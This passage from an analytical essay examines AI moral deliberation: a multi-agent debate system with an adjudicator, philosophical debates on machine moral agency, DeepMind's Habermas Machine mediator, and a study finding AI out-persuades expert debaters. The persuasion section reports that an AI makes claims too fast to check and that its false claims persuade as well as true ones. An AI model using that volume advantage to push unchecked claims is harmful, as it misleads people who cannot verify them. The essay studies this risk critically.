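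Each agent argues from an assigned view of knowledge, such as empiricism, and keeps a structured record of its beliefs. The record contains a thesis, supporting claims, definitions, assumptions, evidence, known objections and open questions. Most of these parts have a strength between 0 and 1, and none may be stronger than the weakest active part it depends on. By default, the strength of the thesis is the average strength of its n claims multiplied by n / (n + 1).

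The thesis has a strength of 0.45 when its three claims average 0.6. The formula gives more strength to a thesis with more claims, sometimes too much. If the agent adds a fourth claim with a strength of only 0.5, the average falls to 0.575 but the thesis's strength rises to 0.46.

In every round, the agents challenge each other's records and answer the challenges. A separate model, the adjudicator, then gives each side one score for logic and one for ethics. The user chooses the logical and ethical standards and how much each score counts:

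total = w_L × logic score + w_E × ethics score, where w_L + w_E = 1

A side wins the exchange if its total exceeds the other's by at least a set threshold. Otherwise the exchange is unresolved. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, the challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.3 for ethics, and the defender scores 0.5 for logic and 0.7 for ethics.

| Weights | Challenger | Defender | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
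| Logic only | 0.80 | 0.50 | The challenge succeeds |
| Half and half | 0.55 | 0.60 | Unresolved |
| Ethics only | 0.30 | 0.70 | The defence succeeds |

The available ethical standards are utilitarian, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics and a mixture of rules and outcomes, and the user can also leave ethics out. After each verdict, the agents must update their records. A defender that loses an exchange has to weaken some part of its position, and one that wins may strengthen it. The rules require these changes whether or not the agent would have chosen them, so they are better evidence about the adjudicator than about what the agent finds convincing.

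In the main test, an empiricist and a supernaturalist debated whether free will exists, ten times under each setting. In one exchange, the supernaturalist claimed that moral responsibility implies free will. The empiricist objected that legal and moral practice also assigns responsibility to deterministic agents, such as corporations. The supernaturalist replied that it meant only the kind of responsibility that makes people deserve blame. The adjudicator gave the empiricist, as challenger, 0.9 and the supernaturalist, as defender, 0.4, because the original claim didn't contain that restriction.

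When the adjudicator considered only logic, the empiricist won eight of the ten debates. It won all ten when the adjudicator combined logic with a deontological standard. With the deontological standard alone, the supernaturalist came out ahead, although the agents' arguments were similar. Giovannelli and Kent conclude that the adjudicator is the main influence on a debate's outcome.

The test supports this conclusion for free will, which is mainly a question of metaphysics. It varied the weight of one ethical standard and didn't compare that standard with another, so it doesn't show that utilitarian and deontological adjudicators would reach different conclusions about, say, the police and the teenager, although this seems likely. The system also debated whether AI should have rights and whether genetically modifying future generations is ethical, but only once each and with the same ethical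 standard. One model, o4-mini, played every part in the experiments.

An explicit standard has an advantage over a hidden one because people can see it and object to it, as they can to the value order in the smart home. But it doesn't remove every hidden influence. Giovannelli and Kent point out that setting the weight for ethics to zero doesn't remove the values a model learned in training, and telling a model to judge like a deontologist produces only that model's idea of deontology.

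### What would count as a better conclusion

Giovannelli and Kent argue that debate is most valuable on questions without a definitive answer, because simple voting already does well on questions that have one. But it is harder to show that debate helped when there is no answer to check against. The hospital-allocation experiment scored conclusions by a moral theory, but only people who accept the theory would accept the scores. Four other standards require fewer assumptions.

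| Standard | What it asks | What these three papers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the group judge similar cases alike and reach the same conclusion when it starts again? | Giovannelli and Kent compared final beliefs across ten debates on one question |
| Coverage | Does the group consider everyone affected and the main objections? | Cooper and Velásquez counted stakeholders and uncertainties in answers from single models; Giovannelli and Kent counted objections in agents' records |
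| Acceptance | Would the people affected accept the decision after hearing the reasons? | Nothing; the agents in Cooper and Velásquez's debates only played the stakeholders |
| Match with human judgment | Does the group reach the verdict that people reach? | Keshmirian and colleagues compared the direction of the shift with published studies of human groups |

Consistency is the easiest of these to test without agreeing on a moral theory. An experimenter could change the speakers' names or order and see whether the verdict stays the same. In CHAL, adding a third agent with a different philosophy made all the agents' final beliefs vary less between debates, although a group can also make the same mistake every time.

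People also disagree about which cases are similar. If models, like people, judge pushing a man more harshly than flipping a switch, the utilitarian boost narrows the gap, because it raises ratings only for personal harm. A utilitarian could say this makes the group more consistent, since the number of deaths is the same in both cases. A deontologist could reply that the group has become worse at recognising an important difference, because pushing the man uses him as a means.

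Coverage has a similar problem, because counting considerations doesn't show how well a group weighed them. When simply told to think step by step, the models Cooper and Velásquez tested named at most one stakeholder in 15% to 31% of answers. Their new prompt reduced this to 1.2% or less. Longer answers don't fully explain the difference, because three of the four models still named more stakeholders with the new prompt than with another that let them write about as much. But the new prompt asks for a list of stakeholders, and removing that instruction lowered the count, so the measure partly tests whether models follow instructions.

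CHAL's records grow for a similar reason, since the rules require a new entry whenever an agent loses an exchange. With the logic-only adjudicator, the supernaturalist's list of objections to its own position grew from 3 to an average of 19. A long list may mean that the agent considered many objections, or only that it often lost. Some additions are also irrelevant, like the talk of "moral resilience" in the wartime discussion.

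Acceptance by the people affected comes closest to what deliberation requires. Cooper and Velásquez used no human raters, and they caution that "procedural multi-stakeholder convergence is not stakeholder consent". Researchers could show real people in each role two decisions, one from a single model and one from a group, without saying which was which. They would also need to show them the reasons and the options the group rejected. Otherwise people might accept a decision because they don't know what they would lose by it.

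*CuriousTogether* had already used human labels to measure accuracy. Keshmirian and colleagues asked 112 people how far each argument in a sample of the models' arguments supported a utilitarian or a deontological approach. Their answers correlated at 0.58 with the models' ratings, which shows that the ratings roughly matched the arguments. The people weren't asked whether they agreed with the arguments or preferred the groups' verdicts.

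The benchmark also depends on whether people judge alone or together. Human groups become more accepting of harm too, so the models' shift would count as an error if the standard were individual judgments, but might count as an improvement if it were group decisions. Choosing between these standards requires a view on whether discussion improves people's moral judgment, and the shift in human groups doesn't show that it does.

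## Whether a machine can take part in moral dialogue

Many philosophers would deny that the language models in a group had deliberated, even if the group judged consistently, considered every objection, satisfied the people affected and matched human judgment. They think only a moral agent can take part in a moral dialogue, and that a machine isn't one. The thin definition of an artificial moral agent doesn't settle this, because it requires neither consciousness nor responsibility.

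### Positions on machine moral agency

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, review the debate and call one side the standard view. On this view, a moral agent must be rational, have free will or autonomy, and be conscious in the sense that there is something it is like to be that agent. The philosopher Deborah Johnson, one of its main proponents, sets four conditions:

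1. The agent causes a physical event with its body.
2. It has an internal state, made up of its own beliefs, desires and similar attitudes, that gives it a reason to act.
3. This state directly causes the event.
4. The event has a morally important effect.

A smart home that calls the police causes an event with a morally important effect. Johnson would say that it fails the second and third conditions because it has no mental states. She adds that its purposes come from its designers, however independently it behaves. If she is right, the house only transmits arguments about the police to the parents, as a letter would, rather than arguing with them itself.

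Defenders of the consciousness requirement argue that competent moral judgment needs empathy and a conscious grasp of values, and that blaming someone is pointless if they can't feel shame or remorse.

Functionalists look for suitable behaviour instead. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require an agent to interact with its environment, change its own state without an immediate outside cause, and use experience to adapt how it changes state. They argue that people can't directly observe each other's mental states and ascribe moral agency because of what they can observe, so a definition of agency needs nothing more. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who also take a functional view, describe a machine that combines programmed principles with learning from human moral judgment, as a child learns through upbringing. Functionalists can use the same comparison against Johnson's point about design,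 since parents supply a child's genes and much of its education, but people don't generally conclude that the child's later actions belong to the parents.

Floridi and Sanders's conditions seem too weak for deliberation, since a chatbot that learns to flatter its users could meet all three. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson come closer to an adequate test by requiring a machine to do the right thing and justify it by citing an acceptable principle. But a machine can cite a principle that played no part in its decision, so a functional test for deliberation would also have to show that the machine changes its view only for good reasons.

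Behdadi and Munthe think the dispute over whether machines can be moral agents offers little practical guidance, because its participants use different concepts of moral agency and even those who insist on consciousness have to judge from behaviour whether it is present. They propose asking how far people should include machines in practices such as assigning responsibility, instead of asking what a moral agent is. They acknowledge a "demarcation problem", which is that it may be hard to find a rule that includes all the humans who belong in the practice without also admitting machines that don't. The older dispute also remains relevant, because if people should blame only those who deserve it, they need to know whether a machine can deserve blame.

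### What a speaker owes the others

The proposal suits dialogue well because dialogue combines several practices, and a machine may be fit for only some of them. A person in a moral dialogue normally asserts what she believes, answers for what she says, and can be blamed if she misleads the others. Suppose the smart home tells the parents that the law requires it to report their son.

A sincere speaker believes what she says. Johnson would deny that the house believes anything, while a functionalist could reply that it does if the rule it states also guides its conduct. The house's statements can at least match its records and actions, and other people can check whether they do. But a match doesn't guarantee that the house's instructions are honest, because a house programmed by its manufacturer to overstate the law would do so consistently. The people behind the machine therefore have to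 vouch for what they built into it and disclose any instruction that serves their own interests.

When the parents ask the house to justify its claim, it can cite the rule, show which sensor reading triggered it, and withdraw the claim if they point out an exception. But it has no stored reason for ranking legality above responsibility, so whoever chose that ranking has to defend it. The parents also need access to someone who can change the ranking, because otherwise the house would still call the police even if they won the argument.

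The machine is least able to take part when the dialogue turns to blame. If the house wrongly reports the boy, it can provide an accurate log, and its makers can correct or reprogram it, but it can't pay compensation or, on the standard view, feel regret. Even Floridi and Sanders, who accept that a machine can be a source of evil, don't think people should blame it. Blaming the manufacturer is also difficult, because it may be unable to predict what a learning machine will do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this leaves a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is to blame for the harm.

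Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, treat the responsibility gap as a practical problem that regulation or convention can solve. They point out that a dog's owner can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it. They also discuss a proposal to make users of self-driving cars pay a compulsory tax or insurance premium. This would compensate victims, though it wouldn't satisfy people who want a particular person punished.

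The house can therefore participate fully in the dialogue only together with someone the parents can identify, reach and hold liable. A machine that nobody answers for can still offer arguments worth considering, as an anonymous letter can, but the parents have little reason to believe a claim just because the machine makes it.

### The case against building them

Even if a machine could take part in moral dialogue, it wouldn't follow that anyone should build one. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the reasons machine ethicists give and find none of them adequate.

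| Reason for building artificial moral agents | Objection |
|---|---|
| Machines will inevitably work in morally important situations | They can do so without a moral role. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, only advises a human operator |
| They would prevent harm | Safety features already do this, such as the sensor that stops a lift door closing on someone |
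| Complex machines are too unpredictable to program for every case | People can restrict where they use such machines |
| The public would trust them | It is inconsistent to expect a machine to be unpredictable and also to trust it |
| They could refuse immoral requests | They would limit people's autonomy, and the right response often depends on the context |
| They would reason better than people | This assumes that we know the moral truths to judge them by, and people who handed over their moral decisions could lose their moral skills |
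| Building them would help us understand human morality | People don't reason morally by applying ethical theories |

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that machine ethicists now have the burden of proof. They recommend a moratorium on the sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continue to study the issues.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight contributors, who disagree about most of the reasons but agree that the research has considerable value. The Andersons reply that the need for machine ethics is inevitable, because developers are building autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, but that they never considered it inevitable for machines to take over moral roles. They would keep humans involved where people disagree about the ethics, and they want designers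 and builders to be blamed for a machine's unethical behaviour. Alan Winfield values the research as a scientific test of whether a computer can model moral behaviour but is sceptical about using such machines in the real world, a position compatible with the moratorium.

Formosa and Ryan dispute the claim that safe machines are enough. A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't try to rescue someone who falls in. Safety also doesn't settle whom a self-driving car should protect when it can't protect everyone, or what a care robot should do when a patient refuses her medicine. Keeping a human in charge of the car's decision would be too slow. Formosa and Ryan accept that moral deskilling is a real danger if people hand over much of their moral work, but regard it as a reason for caution in particular settings. They want to decide case by case which machines need moral reasoning.

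This is a good answer to the claim that safety features are always sufficient, but a weaker one to the case for the moratorium, because it doesn't show that a care robot can yet balance a patient's safety against her autonomy well enough to be sold.

Some of the objections also change if the machine can deliberate. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether a good robot would fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. A robot that deliberates could raise its concern, listen to her reasons and then fetch the wine. In another of their examples, a woman trying to escape domestic violence can't start her car because its breathalyser detects alcohol. If the car could consider her explanation, it might let her leave, but drunk drivers could then invent an attacker. As for deskilling, a machine that gives reasons could exercise people's moral judgment instead of replacing it, as long as they can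 still disagree with the machine.

### The Habermas Machine

A machine can also help people deliberate without arguing for a position of its own. The best-documented example is the Habermas Machine, a mediator from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it from two versions of Chinchilla, an older language model. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question:

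1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model generates many candidate statements for the group.
3. The other model predicts how each member would rank the candidates. A voting rule combines the predictions in a way that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote.
4. The members rank the leading statements themselves, then privately write criticisms of the winner.
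5. The machine produces revised statements. The members rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, including a demographically representative sample that took part in a virtual citizens' assembly. In one experiment with 75 groups, a member of each group acted as mediator. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine would outperform professional mediators.

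In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They may have preferred it because they had put more effort into it or had seen it last. Tessler and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements came from a machine that hadn't received the criticisms. Members gave higher rankings to the statements that used the criticisms, which is good evidence that the criticisms improved the result. Members' views also converged after mediation, but not when people exchanged opinions directly.

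The machine selects statements that it predicts people will endorse, and people may endorse a statement because it leaves out what they disagree about. Independent judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the human ones, which is evidence that they were not merely vague. The judges found no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human ones in whether they included the minority's view. According to a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the machine at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but gave the minority too much weight after the criticisms.

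Another objection is that the members write to the machine and read its statements, so they don't have to answer one another as they would in the actual discussion that Habermas requires. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the study, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation.

The later essay also considers how the procedure could be unfair. The model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English, and their predicted votes would then misrepresent them. The essay suggests accounting for the model's uncertainty about each person, but notes that this can't fully correct a biased model. Operators could also choose a voting rule that gives minorities more influence.

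As a mediator, the machine needs to represent other people's opinions faithfully, but it doesn't need sincere beliefs of its own about the voting age. It has more influence than a messenger because it chooses which of people's reasons the group reads, and its operators have to answer for those choices. Tessler and colleagues found that different groups' views on some controversial issues moved in similar directions, and they report that bias in the AI didn't cause this. Future operators would need to check for such bias again, especially with a more persuasive model.

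### When one party persuades much better

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how persuasive recent models and people are. Their preprint, which first appeared in June 2026, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

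| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI and a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

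The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per message with almost no delay, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

The groups of persuaders that made more claims shifted attitudes more, but the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Judging by the reported figures, coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, so the restricted AI made more than twice as many and was still no more persuasive. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

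These conversations were persuasion rather than deliberation, because the persuader's position was fixed. But a machine with the same abilities could dominate a deliberation, which wouldn't be unfair in itself. If the smart home has better information about the law than the parents do, its legal arguments should carry more weight than theirs.

The unfairness arises because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of false claims also had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims would mean a new one about every 23 seconds. A participant may be allowed to question every claim but not have time to do so. Strict turn-taking doesn't solve this, since the experiments already used it.

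Telling people that they are talking to a machine probably wouldn't restore the balance. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. A label is still useful because people who see it know to look for whoever is responsible. They also need to know who chose the machine's position, what instructions it received and whether a good reason could change it. If no reason could, the machine is an advocate, and its operator should present it as one.

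Limits on length and speed have better experimental support, but the limit in the experiment only reduced the AI's effect to that of coached debaters, which is about twice that of a random member of the public. The teenager in the smart home would still be at a disadvantage. A stricter limit could remove this disadvantage, but it would also cut information that the family might need. The teenager could instead have his own AI advocate. This would make the contest more equal but give power to the companies that supply the advocates, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

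None of these measures ensures that the machine's claims are true. Listeners can't reliably detect false claims, so the machine's operator should have to provide sources, and someone independent should check the claims that the decision depends on.

If the decision isn't urgent, the group can also wait. In a follow-up survey five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Waiting would weaken the influence of good arguments as well as bad ones, so the group would need to keep a record of the reasons and reread it before deciding.
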